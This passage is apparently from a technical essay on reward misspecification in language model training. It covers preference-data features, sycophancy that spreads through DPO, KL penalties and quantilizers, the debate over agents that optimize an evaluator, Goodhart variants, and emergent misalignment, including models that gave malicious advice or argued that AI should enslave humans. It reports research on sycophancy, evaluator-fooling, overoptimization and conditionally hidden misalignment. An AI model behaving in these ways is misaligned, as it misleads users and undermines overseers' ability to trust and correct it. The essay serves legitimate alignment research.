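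Other methods find the descriptions by looking for features that predict choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to do this and found that a few readable features account for most of the signal in seven datasets. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a similar analysis of six datasets, found that five to ten concepts, including "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers", account for much of the signal. These results are compatible with the 65% for constitutions, because annotators' choices are partly noise that no description could predict.

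Fitting a preference model to written features can reveal a reward that nobody would have specified. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a linear preference model to 50 such features. On HH-RLHF, the feature with the largest positive weight was "includes educational content", which sounds reasonable. On SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, it was "conveys surprise or unexpectedness". Surprise may correlate with popularity in Reddit comments, but training a policy on this score would reward it for sounding surprised regardless of the topic.

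A description that explains most of the score on ordinary responses may still fail to explain why the top response scores highest. Suppose written features explain 90% of the variance in the score, and the rest is an independent remainder. If both parts are normal, the remainder also contributes about 10% of the top score among 1,000 responses, so the description still works well. If the remainder is heavy-tailed, it can almost entirely determine which response scores highest. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) classifies features by whether they are associated with human preferences. One of its positive features covers privacy, respect and responsible communication. This classification helps explain typical choices, but it does not show which features would dominate an optimized response.

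Developers can also use a written rubric as the reward. A language model scores each response against the criteria, and developers train the policy on the total score. The rubric is easy to read and revise, but the policy is optimized against the judge's interpretation of it. Adding criteria reduces only some of the judge's errors. If the judge makes independent errors on ten criteria, the error in their average is about a third as large as the error on a single criterion. If the judge gives confident-sounding responses too much credit on all ten, averaging doesn't reduce the error, and training will tend to make the policy sound more confident. The disagreements that Clifford and colleagues measured are therefore a useful warning that the text of a rubric alone does not determine the reward when two judges read it differently.

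### Sycophancy that no single example shows

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. One explanation is that people prefer responses that agree with them, and models trained on their choices learn to agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found only limited support for this in three human preference datasets. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

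Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that models can become sycophantic even when trained on data that doesn't visibly favor agreement. They studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its training data. In their test, when the user objected to a correct answer to a factual question, the model gave up that answer in 12% of cases before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32% afterward.

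Nearly half of the 260,000 pairs came from a method called delta learning. For these pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the chosen responses, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones. The large model gives better answers, but it gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one in the test.

The Bradley–Terry model shows why this matters. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that the models behind the chosen and rejected responses write $y$. Given a pair $y_1$ and $y_2$, the odds that $y_1$ is the chosen response are

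$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}.$$

These are exactly the Bradley–Terry odds for the reward

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}.$$

The best-fitting reward therefore describes every difference between the two models, including those the developers did not intend to reward. Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 versions of OLMo on responses from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained model's rate. When they swapped the labels in the original delta learning data, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell from 35% to 0.6%. Training only on the chosen responses produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy that DPO did.

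The pairs themselves appear to discourage sycophancy. A user corrects a fact in only 11 of them, and none of these shows sycophantic agreement. A judge model found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair accepted a false claim by the user, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

A difference between chosen and rejected responses can be too small to notice in a single pair but still detectable across the whole dataset. Suppose the difference along some direction has mean 0.05 and standard deviation 1. It is positive in 52% of pairs, so you can learn almost nothing from a single pair. But over 75,000 pairs, the average has a standard error of only 0.0037, which puts 0.05 almost 14 standard errors above zero. Gradient descent adds up the contributions of all the pairs, so it can pick up a difference that someone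 reading the pairs would miss.

Filtering experiments by Blank and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Removing the 60,000 pairs that pointed most strongly along a sycophancy direction had little effect on the trained model. A random sample of about 75,000 delta learning pairs was enough to reproduce the full increase. The evidence is limited to one test of sycophancy and trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

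A search over the whole dataset may succeed where reading examples fails. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studied preference pairs that taught models a trait despite looking unrelated to it, and its search recovered prompts that reflected the trait. The method used to create that data selects the pairs that best convey a chosen trait, so the trait may be easier to find in those pairs than in OLMo's data. When Blank and colleagues applied the same selection method to the delta learning pairs, the selected pairs made models hardly more sycophantic than randomly chosen pairs did.

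Fel and colleagues also found few sycophantic examples in OLMo's data, and a judge flagged more rejected responses than chosen ones as sycophantic. They left the data unchanged and penalized the model during DPO when its preference for the chosen response depended on a sycophancy direction. The best version kept sycophancy near its pre-DPO level and preserved nearly all the benchmark gains. The approach also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. But they had to know that sycophancy was the problem to build the direction, so the same penalty would not protect against an unwanted difference between the two Qwen models that nobody had thought to test.

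## Limiting optimization by staying close to examples

A policy can copy the responses in a set of examples, or it can maximize a score. Training a language model on a reward usually combines the two, starting from a base policy trained to imitate examples and then raising the score while limiting how far the policy moves from that base. The limit helps when responses with mistakenly high scores are rare among the examples. How much it helps depends on how one measures the distance.

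### The KL penalty

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the base policy writes response $y$, and $r(y)$ the score of that response. The most common method looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the base policy. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

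To see why, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. When $\beta$ is very large, $\pi^*$ is close to the base policy, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, its probability concentrates on the highest-scoring response that the base policy can produce.

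Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have base probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and scores 0, 1 and 3. At $\beta = 1$, the unnormalized weights are 0.90, $0.09e = 0.245$ and $0.01e^3 = 0.201$. They sum to 1.346, so C gets 15% of the probability. At $\beta = 0.3$, C's base probability is multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and C gets over 98%.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average score | Average value if C is worthless |
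|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| β = 1 | 66.9% | 18.2% | 14.9% | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| β = 0.5 | 16.1% | 11.9% | 72.0% | 2.28 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 98.5% | 2.97 | 0.01 |

The last column shows the true average if C's score is an error and C's true value is 0. A little optimization still helps, because it also makes B more likely. The true average peaks at 0.19 when $\beta$ is about 0.79, then falls almost to zero as optimization increases, while the average score keeps rising. Three responses are enough to produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in language models. If C is harmful, with a true value of −3, even optimizing at $\beta = 1$ lowers the true average from 0.06 to −0.27.

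Adding an error $e$ to a response's score multiplies its weight by $\exp(e/\beta)$. Making the response ten times rarer in the base policy offsets only $2.3\beta$ of error, which is 0.7 points at $\beta = 0.3$. At that setting, an error of 6.2 points cancels out a base probability of one in a billion. If errors are light-tailed, ones that large may never occur, but heavy-tailed errors can outweigh the penalty.

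The penalty also depends on the base policy giving low probability to responses people would not want. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model's base policy only predicts what people would write. They show that if this base policy is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, the KL penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent.

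For example, suppose the trusted people would never write response C, but the predictor was trained on too few examples to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that sometimes writes C then has infinite KL divergence from the people, but its divergence from the predictor is at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, even if it always writes C.

### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, another compromise between copying and maximizing. It ranks actions by score and samples from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. With $q = 1$ it copies the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that distribution can produce. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to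 take them.

In the three-response example, the top 10% of the base distribution consists of C and B. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ therefore chooses C 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. If C is worthless, the quantilizer's average value is 0.90, compared with 0.19 for the best possible KL-regularized policy. The quantilizer uses scores only to rank actions, so raising C's score from 3 to 3 million would not change its behavior. With that higher score, a KL-regularized policy at any ordinary $\beta$ would choose C almost every time.

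The two methods limit different things, so this doesn't make quantilizers better in general. A quantilizer limits how many times more likely any single action can become, while the KL penalty limits the average logarithm of that ratio. With the KL penalty at $\beta = 1$, C is about 15 times as likely as in the base policy. A quantilizer that allows the same increase scores 1.30 on average instead of 0.63, but it never chooses A, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 2.3 instead of 0.33.

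**The cost bound.** Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm an action does that its score leaves out, and let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Actions above the cutoff have $Q(a) = D(a)/q$, and those below it have $Q(a) = 0$. If the cutoff falls within an action's share of the probability, only the part above the cutoff counts. In every case, $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. Since costs are never negative, multiplying by $c(a)$ and summing gives

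$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

The quantilizer's expected damage is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. If people take an action that does 1,000 units of damage once in 100,000 decisions, the average damage is 0.01 units per decision. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes that action at most once in 10,000 decisions, so its average damage is at most 0.1 units per decision. If the action has the highest score, a maximizer takes it every time.

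*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better worst-case guarantee than quantilization in this setting. If a strategy makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the base distribution, that action could carry all of the hidden cost.

Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar bound. A response $y$ can be selected only if it appears among the $n$ samples, and it appears $n\,\pi_0(y)$ times on average. Its probability of being selected can't exceed that number, so the expected hidden cost is at most $n$ times the base cost. For the best of 1,000 responses, this is the same guarantee as for a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$.

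### What the bound needs from the base distribution

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's average harm, so it is useful only if ordinary behavior is already very safe. With $q = 0.01$, it allows up to 100 times that harm. If the base is a model trained to imitate people, the bound is a multiple of the model's average harm, which may be higher than that of the people it imitates. The base must also contain enough good actions for the top fraction to be worth choosing from.

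The proof also requires that hidden effects are never beneficial. Suppose 95% of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 5% have a hidden harm of 19. The average hidden effect is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. But if the harmful actions have the highest scores, a quantilizer with $q = 0.05$ chooses only harmful actions.

Carey extends the guarantee to cases where hidden benefits can't exceed some amount $b$. If the average hidden harm in the base distribution, after subtracting benefits, is at most $k$, the quantilizer's is at most

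$$\frac{k + (1-q)\,b}{q},$$

which gives 19 in this example. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution exactly has any guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits aren't, either copying or maximizing has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

Repeated decisions weaken the bound as well. If a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ chooses each step of a ten-step plan separately, the whole plan can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Ranking whole plans restores the factor of 10, but requires a base distribution over whole plans and a way to score them.

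An agent might also hand its task to a maximizer, since that would be an effective way to get a good score. An agent that only needs a score above some threshold has no reason to avoid this. A quantilizer will rarely do it if people rarely do, though it may do it up to $1/q$ times as often as they do.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose scores left out part of the goal. One was a video pinball game in which a player can score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Another was to move a one-legged robot forward, but the score measured only how far it leaned forward. Carey recorded or collected human play, kept the top fraction by score, and trained a network to imitate it.

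The quantilizers did better on the true goal than reinforcement learning in all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the recordings, imitating the top 1% clearly helped with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the pinball game and in the third task, driving a car out of a valley. The theoretical guarantee applied only in the pinball game.

One reason may be a lack of data, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four games. The theorem assumes we can sample exactly from the top fraction, while an imitator trained on a few examples only approximates it.

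### Should an agent aim for a high evaluation?

Limiting the search is one response to errors in a score. In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued for a more basic change, which is not to build agents whose goal is a high score in the first place. Turner's example is an agent that is supposed to make diamonds. The agent proposes plans, and an evaluator predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. The argument runs roughly as follows:

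1. The agent's final goal is to find the plan that the evaluator scores highest.
2. A capable agent can search an enormous range of plans.
3. Any evaluator that people can build will overrate some of these plans, and some overrated plans will score higher than any plan that really makes diamonds.
4. The better the agent is at searching, the more reliably it will therefore find a plan that fools the evaluator.
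5. Agents don't have to work this way. An agent can want diamonds, and use evaluations only to choose among the plans it happens to consider.
6. We should therefore stop trying to build agents that optimize an evaluator's output, instead of trying to make the evaluator impossible to fool.

Turner illustrates the fifth step with two imaginary children. One wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so he has a reason to look for ways to deceive her. The other wants to work hard. He may walk away from a chat about video games before class because he notices that it will distract him, without searching for the plan he would rate most highly.

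Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that could withstand an agent of similar intelligence, and 90% confident even if the evaluator was somewhat smarter. The argument doesn't apply to agents with only a few possible actions. It also doesn't rule out scoring an agent's behavior during training, because a reward can change how an agent behaves without becoming what the agent wants.

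Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, replied on the Alignment Forum that the fifth step compares a flawed evaluator with perfectly instilled values. Training could also produce a child who values challenging work and keeps enrolling in harder courses and getting worse grades. If developers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward an agent for it, the agent may learn to want pictures. Its plans will then be highly optimized for the wrong thing, even though it isn't trying to fool anyone. Shah concluded that Turner had shown a problem with one approach but not that the alternative was safer.

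Shah also questioned the third step, arguing that an evaluator has to be right only about the plans the agent can find. The evaluator could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject plans that would make the agent smarter without also improving the evaluator.

Turner answered that values can tolerate more error than evaluators. A gap in a diamond-seeking agent's values may keep it from looking for diamonds in some situations, but a single badly overrated plan can be disastrous for an agent that searches for the highest score. An agent with its own values also has a reason to avoid misjudging them. Shah's counterexample is an agent that wonders whether a cheaper, slightly impure product still counts as diamond. When it looks for efficient plans, it is in effect also searching for weak points in its concept of a diamond.

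The researcher Steven Byrnes thought the argument really applied to simple evaluators that never change. He also argued that giving the agent its own values merely hides the conflict. The agent may understand "diamond" differently from its programmers, in which case they would still see it as exploiting an error. After further discussion, Turner attributed much of this disagreement to unclear writing and specified that the argument was about agents that mainly or only optimize the evaluator's output.

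The third step is the weakest, because it depends on the size of the errors. When errors are normally distributed and independent of value, searching harder finds more overrated options, but the chosen option also keeps getting better. The argument holds only if errors are large enough to outweigh real merit, as heavy-tailed errors can be. It is more convincing for plans that people couldn't have thought of, since nobody has checked the evaluator on plans like these.

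The first step describes an agent's goal, and a language model trained on a reward model's scores need not have that goal. Overoptimization still occurs in such models because training itself selects for high scores. This supports Shah's point that removing the goal from the agent doesn't remove the problem. KL penalties and quantilizers instead weaken the second step by making the agent favor plans that are reasonably common in the base distribution. The drawback is that the agent will rarely find a good plan that people would almost never come up with.

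### Updating a direction during training

Staying close to a description also works only if the description keeps its meaning as the model changes. That meaning can change, as it did when Fel and colleagues penalized a bird classifier for relying on the background.

Training the whole network and recomputing the background direction every 100 steps, as a difference of means over paired images, gave a worst-group accuracy of 93% to 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty. Ordinary training gave 51.6%. Applying the penalty at a middle layer gave 85.9% to 93.8%.

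Without a penalty, the background direction hardly moved during training. The fixed penalty led the network to represent the background along a new direction.

For example, let the background be $b = 1$ for water and $b = -1$ for land, and let $s$ be the evidence from the bird itself. The activation is $(b, s)$, and the classifier's score is $r \cdot (b, s)$. A penalty on the first entry of $r$ leads to $r = (0, 1)$, so the score is $s$, as intended. If the earlier layers change slightly and produce $(b,\ s + \varepsilon b)$, the score depends on the background again, but the penalty is still zero.

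Gradient descent on the squared error makes exactly this change. The label $y$ equals $b$ in every training image, and $\varepsilon$ grows at a rate proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - \text{score})\,b].$$

If the bird's evidence accounts for 0.8 of the label on average, this quantity is 0.2, so $\varepsilon$ starts to grow immediately, even from zero. $\varepsilon$ stops growing once the classifier makes no more errors that the background could help correct. Fel and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models.

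Recomputing the difference of means now gives $(2, 2\varepsilon)$. The penalty on this direction is zero when $r = (-\varepsilon, 1)$, and the score is then

$$-\varepsilon b + s + \varepsilon b = s.$$

The correction removes the background's contribution but brings back the error that made $\varepsilon$ grow. In the bird classifier, the network's reliance on the background dropped sharply after each update and could grow again if the next update came too late. How often to update therefore depends on the learning rate and on how much the background would still help.

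The images and the averaging rule stayed the same, and only the vector changed. A developer who wants to update a direction this way therefore needs to keep the examples that define it.

In another experiment, Fel and colleagues found that updating was not necessary when they trained two chat models to give fewer harmful answers. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that refused less than the original. They ran each answer through a frozen copy of the initial model and measured how far its activations pointed along the difference between the mean activations for harmful and safe answers. They used this measurement as the reward, alongside a KL penalty toward a teacher model.

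They compared this with an earlier method that refits a probe on the model after every training step and lowers the probe's reading directly by gradient descent. For each method, they chose the least harmful version of the model that kept at least 95% of its original usefulness and answered at least 80% of a set of safe questions.

| Method | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Safe questions answered, Mistral | Safe questions answered, Llama |
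|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.70 | 0.71 | 98% | 98% |
| Updated probe | 0.16 | 0.19 | 98% | 90% |
| Frozen difference of means | 0.01 | 0.01 | 80% | 86% |

The frozen direction reduced harmfulness much further but also led to more unnecessary refusals. Freezing alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Fel and colleagues got about the same result with a difference of means that they recomputed on the changing model after every step and also used as a reward. The probe method differs from both in the type of direction and in how the direction is used in training, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters more. They also ran each setting only once.

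The two experiments are compatible because they apply the direction to different activations. The bird classifier's penalty applies to the activations of the network being trained, so a fixed vector gradually stops matching them. In the harmlessness experiment, the direction and the activations it is used to score both come from the frozen copy, so they stay matched however much the trained model changes.

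The trained model can still overoptimize its answers when the copy is frozen. With much longer training, its answers became long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores but were useless.

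## What a divergence shows about misspecification

If an averaged and a trained version of a target come out different, it is tempting to conclude that one of them must be wrong. Written out, the argument is:

1. Both specifications aim at the same target.
2. Each succeeds by its own measure.
3. The two specifications differ.
4. Two different specifications of one target can't both be right.
5. Therefore, at least one of them misspecifies the target.

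The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise can fail.

Two specifications can share a name but have different targets. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend that researchers state their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. For a refusal probe, the estimand is how well activations predict refusal, while for a refusal steering vector it is how much refusal changes when someone changes the activations. A name can also be misleading. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), as in earlier work, the "refusal direction" is the difference of means between 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, so it describes a difference between requests, although its name refers to the model's answers.

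A system that succeeds by its own measure may still fail at the target. For example, the top-scoring response out of 1,000 had a score twice its true value. Inferring misspecification from a divergence doesn't strictly require that the system succeed by its own measure, but without that success, the divergence may only mean that a training run went badly.

The difference also has to be larger than chance would produce and relevant to which specification is right. The refusal vectors with low cosine similarities worked through largely the same circuits, so their different directions provide little evidence about which one is right.

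Two different specifications can both be right whenever the target leaves room for choice. If one vector produces formal German and another informal German, both meet the target "answer in German". If the developer cares about formality, the mistake was leaving it out of the target, and neither procedure is at fault.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

A divergence can have at least five causes, and each calls for a different repair.

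| Cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The procedures answer different questions | Each specification wins on its own measure, and more data doesn't close the gap | Score both specifications on both measures |
| The objective leaves several solutions open | Runs with equal losses behave differently on unusual inputs | Change only the random seed and compare behavior on unusual inputs |
| The sample is small or noisy | Two halves of the data give results that differ about as much as the two methods do | Repeat both methods on separate, larger samples |
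| The search exploits an error in the score | The score keeps rising while independent judgments level off or fall | Vary only the amount of optimization and use a measure that the search didn't see |
| The examples or words miss part of the target | Every run makes the same mistake on a kind of case the examples lack | Add examples of that kind and repeat |

It makes sense to check for noise first because it is easy to test for and can be mistaken for the other causes. Emneby and colleagues give two signs that a direction is related to a target only by chance: its covariance with the target is no larger than the standard error, and the covariance doesn't reappear in a separate sample. But noise can't explain every failed probe, since their least-squares probe also failed to steer the small transformer, for which the data were exhaustive.

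### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. Such a procedure corresponds to an objective that several solutions satisfy.

One of their examples is a simulated epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

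$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}.$$

Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.15$ with $D = 20$ both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. In this model, the share of people infected at the peak is $1 - (1 + \ln \beta D)/\beta D$, which is 6% for the first pair and 30% for the second. The forecast depends on where the search for $\beta$ and $D$ starts, even though the forecaster fits the correct model, the one that generated the simulated data.

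D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the copies. On heavily pixelated photographs, accuracy averaged 20% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. They also retrained a language model to rate how similar two sentences are. Its agreement with human ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between its gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

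The examples can also favor the wrong solution. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink improves predictions on such data, so every well-trained copy should learn to use it. An error that recurs in every run therefore suggests a problem with the examples, while one that appears only with some random seeds suggests that the objective leaves more than one solution open.

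However, the seed test can miss an open objective, because changing the seed explores only a few of the possible solutions and training may produce the same one every time.

### Four types of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

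- *Regressional:* selecting high scores also selects large errors, as in the best of 1,000 responses. This happens with every imperfect measure. It is the mildest way for a search to exploit an error in the score.
- *Extremal:* selecting high scores leads to cases where the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds beyond its design limit. Here the search exploits an error that exists because the original examples didn't cover such cases.
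- *Causal:* acting on the measure breaks its connection to the goal. A teacher who changes students' grades does not improve their learning. Steering along a probe direction can fail in the same way, because what indicates a concept and what produces it are different questions.
- *Adversarial:* someone with other goals takes advantage of the measure. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A seller who gives a discriminatory soft prompt a harmless nearest-word reading would be another example. An adversary can deliberately create several of the causes in the table, for instance by leaving revealing cases out of the examples.

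The types don't determine how much damage optimization does. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tails of the difference between measure and goal affect which form occurs.

Goodhart's law applies when someone selects for a measure or acts on it and the measure then stops tracking the goal. Underspecification can occur even when the measure has no error. In the epidemic example, both pairs of numbers fit the early data perfectly, so searching harder for a good fit would not help choose between them.

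### Narrow training and broad misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al.) describes training GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics and argued that AI should enslave humans. Gradient descent produced a broader behavior than the one the training examples describe.

Training on bad advice has a similar effect. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on innocent questions with subtly harmful answers. It then tested the model on 24 open-ended general questions and on new questions from the training topic. A judge model rated each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

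They compared several ways to keep the misalignment from spreading:

- A KL penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions on the training data.
- A persona vector, which is the difference of means between responses to "evil" and "helpful" system prompts. Adding it during training supplies the unwanted trait, so the weights have less reason to learn it.
- An inoculation prompt, which tells the model to be evil during training and is absent afterward.
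- Benign examples amounting to 5% of the data, either random or selected. The selected ones were much less probable under misaligned models than under an aligned one.

| Share of misaligned answers | General, after medical training | Medical | General, after legal training | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 19.8% | 51.7% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Persona vector | 0.2% | 29.7% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
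| Inoculation prompt | 9.8% | 52.5% | 16.5% | 18.1% |
| Random benign examples | 4.4% | 52.0% | 2.3% | 21.2% |
| Selected benign examples | 1.5% | 52.4% | 0.8% | 21.7% |

Each figure comes from a single run. With the selected benign examples, the model gave about as much bad advice on the training topic as it did with no safeguard, but it rarely misbehaved on the general questions. Training can therefore reach a narrow solution, at least as measured by these questions.

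Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that training usually produces the general solution because it is easier to learn. As Kaczér and colleagues summarize the work, general misalignment is more stable than narrow misalignment and requires a smaller change to the parameters.

Even a rank-one adapter can cause emergent misalignment, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Such an adapter adds one trained vector to a layer's output, scaled by $u \cdot x$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $u$ is also trained. For example, suppose the added vector produces bad advice, and $x$ is $(3, 1)$ for medical questions and $(3, 0)$ for all others. Training requires a scale of 1 on medical questions.

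| Solution | $u$ | Length of $u$ | Strength on medical questions | Strength on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| General | (1/3, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from zero | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 1 | 0.9 |

Gradient descent can only move $u$ along $(3, 1)$ because all the training questions are medical, so it ends up close to the general solution. The narrow solution has to be three times as long as the general one because it doesn't use the large entry that all questions share. It is also less stable. If we add noise a tenth as long as $u$, the strength on medical questions can change by up to 0.32 for the narrow solution and 0.11 for the general one.

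The same example suggests why a few benign examples help so much. If training also requires a strength of 0 on one other question, $(0, 1)$ is the only solution with zero loss, however small that question's share of the data. A KL penalty on medical questions instead makes $u$ shorter without changing its direction, so it weakens the narrow and the broad behavior by the same proportion. In the experiment, however, the penalty reduced medical misalignment by 31% and general misalignment by 92%. The cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned may explain part of this difference, because a moderate shift can move many borderline answers across it.

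Soligo and colleagues also used a KL penalty to prevent the broad behavior, but misalignment generalized again after a little training without the penalty. This fits the example, where any further training step on medical questions points along $(3, 1)$ and so affects behavior on other questions almost as much as on medical ones.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that real models resemble the example. Narrow training shifted activations in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test prompts. They also looked for less misaligned solutions by changing only the learning-rate schedule while training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. No schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. The largest apparent advantage shrank when they evaluated more answers, as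 we would expect if it were noise.

The benign examples show that the objective has at least two solutions and that training is strongly biased toward one of them. Rerunning the training in slightly different ways would therefore wrongly suggest that the objective has only one.

Whether the examples or the optimizer misspecified the target depends on what the developer wanted. If the target was bad medical advice and normal behavior otherwise, the examples covered only the bad advice. They left the scope open, and the optimizer reached the broader solution because it favors small changes. This tendency is often useful. A developer who trains a model to be honest about a few topics usually wants it to be honest about all of them, so a narrow solution would be the mistake.

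The examples can also limit how broadly the behavior generalizes by giving a reason for it. Betley and colleagues prevented broad misalignment by adding a benign reason for the insecure code to the training data, such as a security class. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a system prompt during training greatly reduced broad misalignment while preserving the narrow behavior. In Kaczér and colleagues' small model, such a prompt only halved general misalignment after medical training.

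An incomplete target may not be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human-written chemistry answers from Stack Exchange. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more. Further training may therefore cause part of the effect by eroding earlier safety training. Superficial properties of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately.

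The models that look narrow may also misbehave in situations the test questions don't cover. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models without a system prompt gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% for uninoculated models. With some system prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that mixing in benign data can leave the same kind of hidden misalignment. It also found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behavior when their activations are closer to those from the inoculation prompt. Kaczér and colleagues' 24 questions are eight questions in three formats, so they could easily miss such triggers.

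### Why agreement is weak evidence

Neither divergence nor agreement between two specifications proves whether either one is right. Suppose a model refuses every harmful prompt in a sample and answers every harmless one. The labels "harmful" and "refused" are then identical, so any method that uses only the activations and labels returns the same direction for both concepts. An average and a probe could agree perfectly on a direction without showing which concept it represents.

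Suppose there is a 30% chance that a set of examples is flawed, and two methods agree 90% of the time when the examples are sound. If both methods use the same examples, they may agree 80% of the time even when the examples are flawed. Agreement then lowers the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 28%. If each method used separately collected examples, and they agreed only 20% of the time when the first set was flawed, agreement would lower the chance of a flaw in that set to 9%.

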